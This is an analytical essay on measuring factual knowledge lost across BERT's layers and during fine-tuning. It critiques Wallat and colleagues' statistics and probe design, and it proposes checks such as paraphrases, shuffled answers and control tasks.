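The 33% for Google-RE, ConceptNet and Squad must be a share of the pooled total, because the figures would be 40% to 54% relative to the last layer. The 18% for T-REx doesn't fit that denominator, which gives at most 17.4% after allowing for rounding in the scores. It fits the gain relative to the last layer, which is 17% before allowing for rounding. So either the two figures have different denominators, or Wallat and colleagues calculated the 18% from individual facts instead of averages over relation types, but they don't say which.

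The 17–60% range has a similar problem. "Contribution to the total" suggests a share of the pooled total, but for pretrained BERT that share never gets near 60%. The range could plausibly come from the loss relative to the last layer, which runs from 17% on T-REx to 54% on Squad, and rounding could put the Squad figure as high as 64%. The range could also include fine-tuned models, some of which lose up to two thirds of their pooled total.

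Wallat and colleagues repeat the 24% figure in the 2021 version without saying what it averages over. A plain average of the four shares is 28%, and rounding could explain the difference only if almost every score were at the end of its rounding range that lowers the average. Weighting the published 18% and 33% by the number of facts in each set gives 23%, which is close but doesn't match.

None of this undermines the basic result, since the scores are clear. But it is better to quote those scores than the percentages of knowledge lost. On T-REx, the last layer scores 29% and all layers together score 34%. Quoting the result this way avoids the impression that 60% of BERT's knowledge is missing from its output.

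### Testing whether a whole relation type is lost

A lost fact could be an isolated accident. If an intermediate layer is better than the last one at a whole relation type, something more systematic is going on. Wallat and colleagues tested this on T-REx, and the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. For each relation type, calculate the mean P@1 at each of the 12 layers.
2. Look for an intermediate layer whose mean is higher than the last layer's.
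3. Test whether the difference is statistically significant, with a threshold of $p < 0.05$.
4. Count the relation types that pass.

In pretrained BERT, the last layer loses 3 of the 41 relation types (7%). The only one named in the paper is "member of", which BERT picks up in the intermediate layers and then loses in the last few. This relation has many right answers (a country can be a member of dozens of organisations), so it would be worth checking whether the last layers give wrong answers or just other right ones.

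The 2020 version defines a lost relation type only by a higher mean and mentions no significance test. The 2021 version adds the threshold, yet the counts are identical for every model. Wallat and colleagues most likely applied a test in 2020 too but did not describe it. Without a test, a type would count as lost if layer 11 yielded just one more correct fact than layer 12, and it would be surprising if only three of the 41 types met that condition.

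Neither version specifies the test, and the choice of test can change the count. Suppose a relation type has 1,000 facts. Layer 10 answers 320 correctly and layer 12 answers 300, including 260 that both answer correctly. So layer 10 alone is right on 60 facts, and layer 12 alone on 40.

A test that treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions finds nothing remarkable in 320 against 300 ($p \approx 0.33$). But both layers answered the same questions, so a paired test is more appropriate. McNemar's test looks only at the facts on which the two layers differ:

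$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0, \qquad p \approx 0.046$$

By this test the relation type is lost, if only just. (With eleven earlier layers to compare against the last one, a careful researcher would also correct for multiple testing, and then this difference would no longer count.)

The example also shows why counting lost facts and counting lost relation types can suggest such different amounts of loss. Layer 12 loses at least 60 facts, but its score is only 2 points lower because it gains 40 facts that layer 10 didn't have. If it had gained 80, the relation type's score would show no loss, even though the 60 facts would still be lost.

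On T-REx, BERT does significantly worse at the last layer on only three relation types, yet about one in seven of the facts that can be retrieved from at least one layer can't be retrieved from the last. The late layers therefore seem to lose some facts and gain others within most relation types, with more gained than lost overall. This makes it hard to argue that BERT discards particular kinds of knowledge, except possibly those three types.

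Wallat and colleagues also repeated the count with looser scoring. If the right word only has to be in the top ten, the share of lost relation types falls to 2%, or one type. This suggests that for at least two of the three types, the last layer often ranks the expected answer near the top but not first. With the top 100, however, the count is back at three. With numbers this small, a change of one or two types is weak evidence, and the lost types may differ between counts.

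### Where in the network the answers appear

Most of BERT's factual answers become readable in the later layers. Average P@1 is low in the early layers and grows steeply after layer 8, almost exponentially according to Wallat and colleagues. P@1 doubles at the last layer for nearly 15% of the relation types in T-REx, or about six. "Official language of" is readable only in the last two layers, and "diplomatic relation" never becomes readable, at least by their scoring.

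Wallat and colleagues suggest that BERT has to identify which words refer to the same person or thing before it can attach facts to them. They cite an earlier finding that this ability is centred around layer 16 of the 24 in BERT-large, so facts would have to come in later layers. Their experiment does not test this hypothesis.

The steep rise doesn't fit well with Wallat and colleagues' explanation for the losses, that the final layers drop facts to make room for knowledge specific to the model's task. Pretrained BERT's task is filling in masked words, which is also what the test measures, so specialising in it should raise the last layer's score. They also warn that good results in the last layers may partly reflect skill at the task. Their explanation is more convincing for the models they fine-tuned to do something else.

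Their warning also means that P@1 may rise after layer 8 without any gain in knowledge. Some facts may already be present at layer 6 in a form that no head trained on word prediction can turn into the right word. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for this in generative models. It reports that intermediate hidden states already represent factual and numerical attributes well, as measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in an attribute that a fitted model accounts for. But when the researchers applied the output head to each layer, signs of an answer in words appeared mostly in the later layers. So a count based on top-ranked words may well miss facts in early layers, which would make the pooled total too low.

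Models newer than BERT show a similar pattern in at least one respect. In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA 2, a family of generative models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 3,070 LAMA questions. They made the questions multiple choice, with nine or ten options each, partly because the lower layers tended to repeat words when asked to produce text. They took the option with the highest log probability as the model's answer.

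The lower and middle layers did very poorly on facts, and the last layer was crucial. Its accuracy was 57.9% for the two smaller models and 58.7% for the largest. These scores are not comparable with BERT's 29%, since picking from ten options is much easier than picking from 30,000 words. On arithmetic and mathematical problems, by contrast, performance often peaked several layers before the end.

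For facts, then, the best-layer total in LLaMA 2 is equal or very close to the last layer's score, as it is in BERT. But Chen and colleagues compared the layers' overall accuracy and didn't count the individual facts that an earlier layer got right and the last layer got wrong. The last layer can lose facts even when it is the most accurate layer, as in the ten-fact example, where it lost two.

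## Checking that the measurement did not create the loss

BERT's last layer ranks the correct word first for 29% of the T-REx questions, and at least one of its 12 layers does so for 34%. Part of that gap would appear even if every layer held the same knowledge, because a separate prediction head for each layer gives twelve chances to rank the correct word first. The heads may also have learned some answers during their own training, and some of the questions are easy to guess.

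### Twelve chances to be right

Suppose a test has 1,000 facts and a model has three layers, each with its own trained head. All three heads answer the same 250 facts correctly. On another 100, the right word and a wrong word have nearly equal scores, so which one scores higher depends on chance details of training, such as the order of the training text. Each head has a 50% chance of getting each of these borderline facts right, independently of the other heads. No head can answer the remaining 650.

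The last layer answers 250 + 50 = 300 facts, or 30%. The pool misses a borderline fact only when all three heads miss it, which happens one time in eight, so

$$\text{pooled total} = \frac{250 + 100 \times (1 - 0.5^3)}{1000} = 33.75\%$$

The last layer appears to have lost 37.5 facts, or 11% of the pooled total, although no other layer contains more facts. With twelve layers instead of three, the pool would reach almost 35% and the apparent loss would be 14%, which is uncomfortably close to BERT's result on T-REx.

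Chance probably doesn't explain all of BERT's loss. The early layers answer few questions, so they add few extra chances of a lucky correct answer, and heads that start from the same pretrained weights probably make many of the same mistakes. Rocky Balboa's birthplace, which falls from first place to 26th, was also not a near tie at the last layer. But near ties do occur. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost equal scores for the composer Conti, and 100 such ties in every 1,000 facts would be enough to produce a 5-point gap.

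Chance losses leave some traces. The correct answers turn up at scattered layers, say 7 and 10 but not 8 or 9, and the right word wins or loses by very little. If the model really holds an answer until layer 10, several neighbouring layers should rank it first by a clear margin. Chance losses also run both ways: in the example, layer 2 answers 25 facts that layer 3 misses, and layer 3 answers 25 that layer 2 misses. (Symmetry alone proves nothing, since late layers may really swap one set of facts for another.)

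Two checks would help. Both are proposals, not established practice.

The first check is to train twelve heads on layer 12 from different random seeds, count the facts that at least one of them gets right, and compare that total with the pooled total over the layers. In the three-layer example, three heads on the last layer would also reach 33.75%, and the loss would vanish. The seeds should vary the starting weights, the training text and its order, or the heads' answers will be too similar and the check will miss most of the noise. The check can also be too strict, because twelve heads on the best layer have more chances to get a fact right than twelve heads spread over the layers, half of them on early layers that are nearly useless.

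The other check is to reword the question and test both layers again. A lost fact passes if the answer can again be read from the same earlier layer but not from the last one. If rewording gives each layer an independent 50% chance of producing the right answer on a borderline fact, that fact passes one time in four. One paraphrase would then cut the 37.5 false losses to about 9, and a second would cut them to about 2.

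Rephrasing a question can also get the right answer from the last layer. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* reports that asking about facts in several ways finds more knowledge than the best single template does. Extra attempts therefore raise the total even when only the last layer is read, and the model might have output some of the "lost" facts if the question had been worded better.

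A fact enters the pooled total if a single head gets it right, even by chance. The storage test of Calderon and colleagues is similarly lenient, because a fact can pass it in any one context. They say that a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly under every phrasing, and also when the question gives the object and asks for the subject.

### Three relation types out of 41

Chance also affects the count of lost relation types. Wallat and colleagues found that BERT loses 3 of the 41 types in T-REx at a threshold of $p < 0.05$. A test with that threshold produces a false positive in one of 20 comparisons where there is no real difference.

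If layers 11 and 12 were equally good at every relation type, a one-sided test for types where layer 11 is better would still flag about 2 of the 41 at the 0.05 level (41 × 0.05 = 2.05), and three or more about a third of the time. A two-sided test would wrongly favour layer 11 on about 1 type, and on three or more about 8% of the time, because half of its false positives would favour layer 12. Wallat and colleagues do not specify whether their test was one-sided or two-sided.

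Having 11 earlier layers to choose from also gives each relation type more chances to count as lost. If the 11 comparisons were independent and none of the 41 types had a real difference, each type would have a $1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 43\%$ chance of counting as lost, and about 18 would. The actual false-positive rate must be far lower, because neighbouring layers tend to get the same facts right.

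Because the last layer is generally better, earlier layers will come out significantly ahead by chance less often. If layer 12 is really 5 points better than layer 10 on a relation type with 1,000 facts, layer 10 will almost never come out significantly ahead by luck. Average P@1 rises steadily through BERT's layers, so most relation types are probably like this.

Working out the net result of these effects requires the scores for each type and layer. Three out of 41 is compatible with three real losses or with none. "Member of" is the most likely to be a real loss, because its P@1 falls over the last few layers rather than dipping at only one.

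The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / (41 × 11), or about 0.0001, but this would miss many real losses. It is better to split the facts of each relation type in half, use one half to pick the best intermediate layer, and use the other half to compare that layer with the last. This leaves 41 comparisons and a threshold of 0.0012. In a paired test on 100 facts that only one of the two layers gets right, the intermediate layer would need to be right on at least 67.

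### What the heads learn for themselves

A head can answer a question correctly because it learned the answer, or which answers are common, in its own training. This creates a false loss only if an earlier layer's head learns something that the last layer's head doesn't. If every head learns from the training text that Rocky is from Philadelphia, the last layer's head will answer correctly too.

The measurement could easily create the loss. All the heads start from BERT's original output head, which already fits the last layer. The heads for earlier layers need more training before their error stops falling, so they may learn more from the training text.

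Answer frequencies are more likely to create a false loss. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 people in a test were born in London, and the head at layer 9 scores 8% by outputting "London" for everyone. If the last layer gives the right birthplace for 60 of those 80 people, the other 20 count as lost facts, even though layer 9 held no information about them.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed how much a very small trained component can raise the score. Their method, OptiPrompt, leaves BERT-base frozen and trains only the prompt. It replaces the words of the template with a few vectors and adjusts them using about 1,000 facts from outside LAMA for each relation type. Five such vectors contain 3,840 numbers, compared with 24 million in one of Wallat's heads. The best version of OptiPrompt raised the score on T-REx from 31.1% with handwritten templates to 48.6%.

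They then tested how many of those answers could be predicted from the training facts alone, without BERT. A rule that always gives the most common answer in the training facts gets 17.3% of LAMA right. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name, gets 24.6%. The training and test facts are about different people and places, but the same answers are common in both.

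A network with BERT's design but random weights contains no factual knowledge, so any correct answer it gives must come from training the prompt. When tested on this network, OptiPrompt still got some facts right, mostly by making the network produce the most common answer. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for real words to put in the prompt, got none right.

But AutoPrompt's clean result on a random network was misleading. For six relation types, it found prompts that made the trained BERT produce the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" for every subject in the test. A component can therefore fail on a random network and still exploit answer frequencies in a trained model, where doing so is easier.

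To separate the two sources, Zhong and colleagues split the test. A fact is easy if Naive Bayes or a BERT that started from random weights, or only from random word vectors, can predict it after training on the other facts. The rest are hard. These are the scores in percent:

| Prompt | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
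| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten templates by 27 points on the easy facts but by only 2 on the hard ones, so nearly all of its improvement is on facts that don't require BERT's knowledge. OptiPrompt also gains most on the easy facts, but it gains 9 points on the hard ones, so it probably does retrieve more of BERT's knowledge than the templates do.

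Wallat's heads are less exposed to this problem in one respect, because they trained on running text and not on lists of facts. But they are thousands of times larger, and the text came from Wikipedia, as do the facts in T-REx. Three checks seem worthwhile:

- Search the heads' training text for passages that contain both the subject and the object of a test fact, and recount without those facts. Wallat and colleagues used a search of this kind on their fine-tuning data.
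- Train the same heads on a BERT with random weights. Whatever they answer correctly, they learned themselves.
- Shuffle the correct answers among the subjects of each relation type and score every layer again. The head that always answers "London" keeps its 8%, while a head that reads something about each person drops sharply. This takes no extra training.

A badly trained head on the last layer would also create false losses, and Wallat and colleagues gave conflicting accounts of how much that head's starting weights matter. Repeating the training several times would show how much they do. Until that is done, BERT's original output head should also be tested on every fact that the retrained head misses.

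### Control tasks

The worry that a probe does the work itself is older than the study of facts in BERT. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "run" might count as an adjective wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

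| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The larger probe is not meaningfully more accurate than the linear one at predicting the real tags, but it can memorise almost any list of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo.

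The part-of-speech probe scores 0.6 points lower on layer 2 than on layer 1, which on its own would suggest that layer 2 has lost some information about parts of speech. But the probe on layer 2 is also much worse at memorising random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe there gets extra answers right by remembering individual words. This matters for measuring lost facts, because a small drop in accuracy between layers may reflect a change in how easy memorising is.

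Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on language model internals, still presents selectivity as the baseline for a probe's accuracy.

The method needs some care when applied to facts. Random tags make a good contrast for parts of speech because parts of speech follow rules. But the pairing of Dante with Florence is as arbitrary as any random tag, and the test is meant to detect memorisation of such pairings. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection even for grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that a lookup table is the best possible solution to a control task, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorisation is a normal part of knowing a language.

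In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a trained prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Tests on randomly initialised models indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags does not depend on the language model. A model whose hidden states identify each word clearly will make any list of tags easier for a probe to learn.

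What matters for facts is whether the probe or the language model did the memorising. Testing only on facts that the probe never saw rules out most direct memorising by the probe, and shuffled answers then show how much it gains from frequencies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used shuffling for geographic facts. It assigned the correct answers to the wrong places at random, retrained the probe, and averaged the results of ten such runs. Where the answer was a number, it reported the share of the error that the real data removed:

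$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

If a probe misses by 200 km on average with real data and by 800 km with shuffled data, the result is 0.75.

A control that shuffles a probe's training labels should shuffle them within the right groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control at all 50 combinations reported for the main layers, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a probe trained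 on facts, the equivalent group is the relation type. Shuffling across types would mix birthplaces with occupations, and a probe could then beat the control just by telling a city from a job.

### Questions that are easy to guess

Sometimes a model can guess the answer from the subject's name. Zhong and colleagues' Naive Bayes classifier gets 62.0% of the manufacturers right, because it learns that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Similarly, an Italian-sounding name is a hint that the person was born in Rome.

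To reduce this, Poerner and colleagues made LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), which leaves out questions with helpful names. When Zhong and colleagues tested BERT-base on it with the handwritten templates, the model's score fell from 31.1% to 21.8%. Always giving the most common answer scores 23.8% on the same questions, so BERT-base did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the subject.

Kalo and Fichtel went further in *KAMEL*. They removed every fact whose full answer appears in the subject's name, such as the sport of the Kenya national rugby league team. They also dropped LAMA's single-token limit on answers, which had restricted it to frequent words. For places, that limit mostly leaves countries and large cities, which are much easier to guess than villages. The best model they tested scored 52.90% on LAMA and 17.62% on *KAMEL*, using a score that penalises both wrong and missing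 answers. The drop doesn't measure guessing alone, because *KAMEL* also covers 234 relation types and its answers average nearly five tokens.

The measurement records a false loss when an early layer's correct answer is only a guess and a later layer changes it. Suppose layer 9 ranks "Rome" first as the birthplace of anyone with an Italian-sounding name, and the last layer switches to "Milan" for a person who was born in Rome. The measurement counts the fact as lost, although layer 9 never encoded where that person was born.

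This could explain the loss of "member of", the one lost relation type that Wallat and colleagues name. It is one of the easiest types in LAMA to guess from the subject. Always guessing the most common training answer is right only 2.2% of the time, but Naive Bayes reaches 59.6%, apparently because it learns to predict FIFA for any subject with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association. If BERT's intermediate layers link "football" with "FIFA" and the last layers weaken that link, P@1 would drop across the whole relation type without BERT losing any knowledge of particular football associations. Nobody seems to have tested this, though recounting "member of" without the football bodies would take a few minutes.

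Researchers should report the loss separately for easy and hard facts. If the last layer loses 15% of the pooled total on both, guessing isn't the cause, but if nearly all the losses are among the easy facts, it probably is. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the split is imperfect, because some hard facts may still be predictable from patterns their classifiers missed, and no score can show whether the model recalled or guessed a given answer.

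### What it means to lose a fact

Suppose a loss survives all these checks. It is still not obvious in what sense the last layer lacks the fact.

Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer before. Let $Z^{(\ell)}$ stand for the hidden states at all positions after layer $\ell$, and $Y$ for the correct answer. The mutual information $I(Y; Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that computation cannot add information about $Y$, so

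$$I(Y; Z^{(12)}) \le I(Y; Z^{(9)})$$

Whatever a decoder can read from layer 12, a powerful enough decoder could read from layer 9. It would only need to contain copies of layers 10 to 12. (This holds for all positions taken together. At a single position, such as the gap, information can grow, because attention brings it in from the rest of the sentence.)

Pimentel and colleagues argue that essentially no information disappears between layers, although the inequality allows it. Two different sentences practically never produce identical hidden states, so a perfect decoder could work out the original sentence even from BERT's output. Given the hidden states for "The capital of Alabama is ___", it could recover the sentence, look up Montgomery in its own table and score 100% at every layer. The test would show no loss, but we couldn't learn anything about BERT from it, because the answer would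 come from the decoder's table.

Imperfect probes can produce apparent losses that are impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's hidden states should contain at least as much information, since they identify both the word and its context. But for parts of speech in Turkish, the best of 50 probes on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, while the best of 50 on fastText left 0.23. Taken at face value, these results would mean that BERT had lost 0.13 bits per word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the difference to limited training data.

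*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way out by building the decoder's limits into the definition. Its example is a set of intercepted messages in code. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Usable information counts only what a given family of decoders $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

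$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that any decoder in the family can reach with access to $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without $Z$. The difference between them, the $\mathcal{V}$-information, can rise through computation, such as when someone decodes the messages, while mutual information cannot. *Data Checklist* (2024) stresses that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

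Usable information can also fall between layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding may have high total information and low usable information. Suppose layer 9 contains a number $x$ that is +1 when the answer is Berlin and −1 when it is Munich. Layer 12 instead contains $u$ and $ux$, where $u$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of $x$. A linear head can't recover the answer from these two numbers, but a decoder that can multiply them can, since $u \times ux = x$. The measured loss at layer 12 therefore depends on the choice of decoder.

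In the BERT counts, a lost fact is one that a particular kind of head, trained in a particular way, could decode from an intermediate layer but not from the last. This doesn't establish that BERT's last layer no longer contains the fact.

Defenders of probing reply that we should measure how easily information can be read, because the model's own output head is also a limited decoder. If only a deep network could extract the answer from the last layer, the model can't express it, however high the mutual information is. Pimentel and colleagues partly agree. They recommend that future work concentrate on ease of extraction, and they grant that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later components can use. But they object that nobody had defined "ease" properly. The number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of it, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent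 any function if that layer is wide enough.

This defence is strong at the last layer, where the output head is what reads the hidden state. It is weaker at layer 9, because the later layers read that state, and a separate head with 24 million parameters may be able to use information that they can't. Only interventions on the model can show whether the answer at layer 9 was available to the rest of the network.

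The same disagreement affects how large a head should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest estimate of the total information. Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes. It seems best to count lost facts with both a small and a large head, using the same design and training at every layer. If a fact counts as lost with the small head but the large one can still read it from the last layer, the fact has only become harder to read. If neither head can read it there, the evidence for a real loss is stronger, though an even larger head might succeed.

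Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) avoid trained probes in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They compress groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and measure the mutual information between the codes. They argue that this avoids confusing what a probe learns with what the model represents. But they caution that the absolute values mean little and that the method describes averages, not individual prompts, so it can't replace a probe for testing whether BERT lost a single fact such as Rocky Balboa's birthplace.

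### A short checklist

1. Run the model's original output head on the last layer, and remove any "lost" fact that it answers correctly.
2. Remove test facts that appear in the heads' training text.
3. Train the same heads on a model with random weights, and report their score.
4. Rescore every layer with the answers shuffled within each relation type.
5. Compare the pooled total with a pool of several last-layer heads.
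6. Confirm each lost fact on at least two paraphrases.
7. Report losses separately for easy and hard facts.
8. For relation types, pick the intermediate layer on one half of the facts, test it on the other half, and correct for the number of types.
9. State the size and training of the heads next to the result, and repeat the count with a head of a different size.

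## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Reading every layer of a model before and after fine-tuning shows whether a fact that has disappeared from the output is lost or forgotten. Wallat and colleagues did this in 2021 for BERT and six fine-tuned versions. Their numbers are now dated, but their definitions apply to any model whose layers researchers can read.

### Forgotten, learned or moved

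Let $B$ be the set of facts that at least one layer of the original model answers, and $F$ the set that at least one layer of the fine-tuned model answers. A fact is forgotten if it is in $B$ but not in $F$, and learned if it is in $F$ but not in $B$:

$$\text{forgotten} = \frac{|B \setminus F|}{|B|} \qquad\qquad \text{learned} = \frac{|F \setminus B|}{|B|}$$

These are some of the possible cases in a 12-layer model:

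| Layers that answer before | Layers that answer after | Result at the output | Result over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 9–10 | Answer disappears | Still readable, now a lost fact |
| 10–12 | None | Answer disappears | Forgotten |
| 9–10 | None | Wrong both times | Forgotten |
| 9–10 | 11–12 | Answer appears | Not learned, since it was readable before |
| None | 11–12 | Answer appears | Learned |

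In Wallat and colleagues' example, BERT correctly predicts 454 facts at one or more layers. After further training on masked words, it no longer predicts 99 of these at any layer but predicts 51 others, for a total of 406, or 48 fewer than before. Relative to the original 454 facts, it has forgotten about 22% and learned about 11%.

The paper's formulas mistakenly intersect each model's facts with the overlap between the two models instead of subtracting the overlap. As printed, both formulas would count the 355 facts that the models share and give 78%.

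Calling a fact "forgotten" also slightly overstates what the method can show. Each fine-tuned model gets its own set of trained heads, so a forgotten fact is one that none of those heads can recover. Chance affects which facts each set recovers, just as it affects the pooled total. In the earlier example with three layers and 100 borderline facts, training a second set of heads on the same model would make about 3% of the facts look forgotten and another 3% look learned. Wallat and colleagues give no such baseline for BERT.

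### Six fine-tuned versions of BERT

Two of the models answer questions by marking the words in a passage that contain the answer. One was trained on SQuAD 1, which has about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, and the other on SQuAD 2, which adds 50,000 questions that their passages don't answer. A third model was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, to rank passages by relevance to a search query. Two more were given further training on BERT's masked-word task, one with SQuAD text and one with MS MARCO text. The last model picks out names of people, places and organisations.

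| Model | Lost relation types | Facts forgotten | Facts learned | Masked-word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 7% | – | – | 2.12 |
| Ranking, MS MARCO | 2% | 34.75% | 16.5% | 2.06 |
| Masked words, SQuAD | 12% | 23.75% | 21.75% | 1.76 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 10% | 42.25% | 31.25% | 1.93 |
| Questions, SQuAD 2 | 17% | 53.25% | 18.75% | 2.78 |
| Questions, SQuAD 1 | 43% | 55% | 15.75% | 2.93 |
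| Names | 26% | – | – | 3.76 |

(The lost relation types come from T-REx, which has 41 types according to the paper. But 43% and 26% are not possible roundings of any fraction of 41. All the published figures fit a total of 42.)

The ranking model loses only one relation type, fewer than BERT, but it has forgotten about a third of BERT's facts. Both can be true because the count of lost relation types compares layers within one model, so it doesn't include facts that are gone from every layer. Wallat and colleagues state in their abstract that ranking models forget the least. This is true of lost relation types but not of forgotten facts, since the model that continued masked-word training on SQuAD forgot fewer.

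In the SQuAD 1 model, by contrast, an intermediate layer is significantly better than the last layer on about 18 relation types. The SQuAD 2 model also loses a lot of knowledge on Google-RE, where its pooled total is three times its last-layer score.

The fine-tuned models score almost the same as BERT up to layer 6 and diverge after that. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, although scores at the lower layers are so low that a difference there would be hard to see.

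The forgotten and learned shares are unweighted averages over the four LAMA sets, so Squad, with about 61 facts that BERT can answer, counts as much as T-REx, with over 11,000. Weighting each set by the number of facts BERT answers moves no average by more than 5 points and does not change how the models rank by forgetting.

### Comparisons that change two things at once

Wallat and colleagues report that the ranking model forgot less than the SQuAD 2 model (35% against 53%) and attribute the difference to the training objective. But the two models were trained on different text as well as different tasks, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the models are hard to compare.

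Other pairs have similar problems:

- **SQuAD 1 and SQuAD 2.** The second task is harder, but it also comes with half as many questions again. The share of lost relation types falls from 43% to 17%, while the share of forgotten facts barely moves (55% to 53.25%). Whatever the cause, it mainly affects which layers can answer, and not how many of BERT's facts survive.
- **Masked words on SQuAD and on MS MARCO.** Wallat and colleagues link the greater forgetting on MS MARCO to the size of the dataset. But MS MARCO also contains a different kind of text, and the model went through far more updates. SQuAD comes from Wikipedia, like much of BERT's original training text and most of the test facts.
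- **Ranking and masked words on MS MARCO.** Here the passages are largely the same and the task differs, though the amount of training probably differs too. The ranking model forgot less (34.75% against 42.25%) but also learned much less, so it ends up with fewer facts in total.

The best comparison is between the SQuAD 1 model and the one that continued masked-word training on the same text. The SQuAD 1 model forgot 55% of BERT's facts, while the masked-word model forgot 23.75%. The task probably explains the difference rather than the training settings, because the masked-word model trained for four passes over the data instead of two and at a higher learning rate, which would be expected to cause more forgetting. It is unclear whether training on question answering removes the facts or only makes them harder for a masked-word head to extract.

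### Why the facts disappear

One possible cause is this mismatch between the new task and the test. To measure it, Wallat and colleagues retrained the output head of the models that had switched to another task, then had each model predict masked words in held-out Wikipedia text. BERT's loss was 2.12, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the right word, assuming the standard natural logarithms. The names model's loss was 3.76, which corresponds to about 2%.

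The names model and the two question-answering models have the worst losses, so mismatch probably accounts for some of their forgetting. It can't account for all forgetting, because both masked-word models predict masked words better than BERT and still forgot 24% and 42% of its facts. The ranking model's 2.06 is harder to interpret because its head had just trained on text from the same collection as the test, while BERT's had not, so the model's small advantage over BERT may come from the head.

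Another possibility is that a model drops facts that the new text doesn't mention. Wallat and colleagues searched the training text for passages containing both the subject and the object of a test fact:

| Training text | Share of Google-RE found | Share of T-REx found | Facts per 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.51% | 11.1% | about 34 |
| MS MARCO | 1.9% | 38% | about 1.4 |

MS MARCO mentions more of the facts than SQuAD does, but spreads them much more thinly. The masked-word model trained on MS MARCO learned more T-REx facts than the one trained on SQuAD (29% against 19%). It also forgot more of them (43% against 21%), so the number of facts mentioned doesn't explain forgetting, though their density might. Comparing the share of mentioned facts that were forgotten with the share of unmentioned ones would test this, but Wallat and colleagues report only the totals.

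They also suspected that BERT is short of room, so that new facts push out old ones. To test this they trained BERT on the LAMA facts themselves, one set after another, and then asked about the same facts. The scores are P@1 in percent, and an epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Training | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | Squad | Rise in masked-word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 29 | 15 | 13 | – |
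| Templates, 1 epoch | 11 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 36% |
| Templates, 10 epochs | 96 | 87 | 88 | 99 | 156% |
| Source sentences with the answer masked, 10 epochs | 17 | 36 | 86 | 99 | 184% |
| Source sentences with random words masked, 10 epochs | 8 | 26 | 32 | 25 | 130% |

Wallat and colleagues' experiment doesn't really establish their conclusion that BERT had to give up general language ability to make room for facts. After ten epochs on the templates, BERT answered about 46,000 of the test facts, up from about 12,000, so it had plenty of room for more facts of this kind. The general ability may have suffered because the training contained no ordinary text to maintain it. When random words were masked during training, the loss rose by 130% although BERT learned few of the facts. The capacity explanation could still hold if BERT was memorising the rest of the sentences. Mixing ordinary text into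 the training would help show which explanation is right.

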